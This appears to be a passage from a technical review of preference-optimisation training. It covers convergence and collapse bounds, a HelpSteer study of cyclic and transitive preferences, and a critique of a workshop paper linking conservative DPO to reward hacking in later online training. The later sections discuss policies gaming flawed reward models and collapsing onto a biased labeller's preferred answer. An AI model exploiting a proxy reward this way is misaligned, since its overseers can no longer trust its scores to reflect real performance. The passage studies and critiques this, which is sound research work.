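P is the table of preference probabilities. The double bars denote the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, here taken after subtracting ½ from every entry of P. This condition is conservative. In the example with a fixed reference, it guarantees convergence only when λ is below about 46%.

With strongly transitive preferences, the danger is that the policy collapses onto one answer. The theorem also requires each answer to do strictly better than the next one down against at least one opponent. At α = 1, the policy's entropy eventually falls every round and approaches zero. When α and λ are both below 1, the top answer's probability eventually stays above

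1 − 1 / (exp(λδ / (2τ(1 − α))) − 1)

where δ is 1 − λ times the smallest difference in average win rate between neighbouring answers, measured against the fixed source. For the three answers in order, with λ = 0.5, α = 0.9, τ = 0.1 and a uniform source, this bound is 0.984. With α = 0 it is negative and says nothing, as it also does when λ is zero or close to 1.

Collapse reduces the variety of answers but does not necessarily lower their quality, since the answer the policy settles on may be the best one. If the preferences come from a flawed labeller, however, the policy collapses onto the answer that labeller prefers, even if it is a worse one.

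Chen and colleagues checked these patterns on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated on several qualities. They kept 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, each covering four answers, and applied the formula for 3,000 rounds. Larger values of α and λ/τ produced stronger oscillation on the tables with cycles and lower entropy on the transitive ones. They did not train any language models, and the cycles came partly from their method, which compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality.

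### Conservative training before an online stage

Some developers train offline first and online afterwards. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in a workshop paper, *Pessimism's Paradox*, that a conservative first stage makes this less safe, even though it starts the second stage close to answers like those the reward model was trained on.

They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, then trained each policy online against the average score of three smaller reward models. The online stage used school maths problems, so they could measure true performance as the share of correct final answers. Their measure of hacking is the Goodhart gap at each step t:

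G(t) = r_proxy(t) / |r_proxy(0)| − r_true(t) / |r_true(0)|

If the reward models' average score rises from 2 to 3 while accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, the gap is 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4. The cumulative gap is the sum of only the positive gaps over the run.

| β in the DPO stage | Cumulative Goodhart gap | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
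| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The cumulative gap rises with β, but Sahoo and colleagues tested only three values of β. If the gap were unrelated to β, the three results would still appear in increasing order one time in six, so the order alone cannot support the claimed p < 0.05. They report no repeated runs and did not test IPO. They also scaled the penalty in the online stage with β, so the runs differed in both stages and the result doesn't show the effect of the first stage alone.

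The measure is unreliable. The gap was negative for most of training, and in the run with the lowest β it fell to about −3 million, probably because the first accuracy measurement was zero. The formula adds a constant of about 0.0000001 to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of about that size. A large negative gap means that accuracy rose much faster than the proxy reward, which is the reverse of hacking, and the cumulative gap excludes negative values. The 31.1 may therefore not be comparable with the other two figures.

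The proposed mechanism has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β lowers the policy's entropy, pushes its answers away from the reward models' training data and so makes the rewards easier to exploit. But the three policies had almost the same entropy after DPO, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof sketch is meant to show that entropy falls as β rises, but it implies that entropy rises. Answers from the more conservative policies were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data.

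The evidence still supports a narrower warning that staying close to the reference during offline training, whether with DPO or IPO, may not protect a policy that later trains against a flawed reward model. In these three runs, a larger β in the first stage did not reduce the measured gap, and the reward models disagreed more about answers from more conservative policies. The online stage also used each DPO checkpoint as its new reference, so its penalty no longer measured distance from the original model. Testing the stronger claim would require the same online penalty for every run, several random seeds, and separate plots of proxy reward and accuracy.
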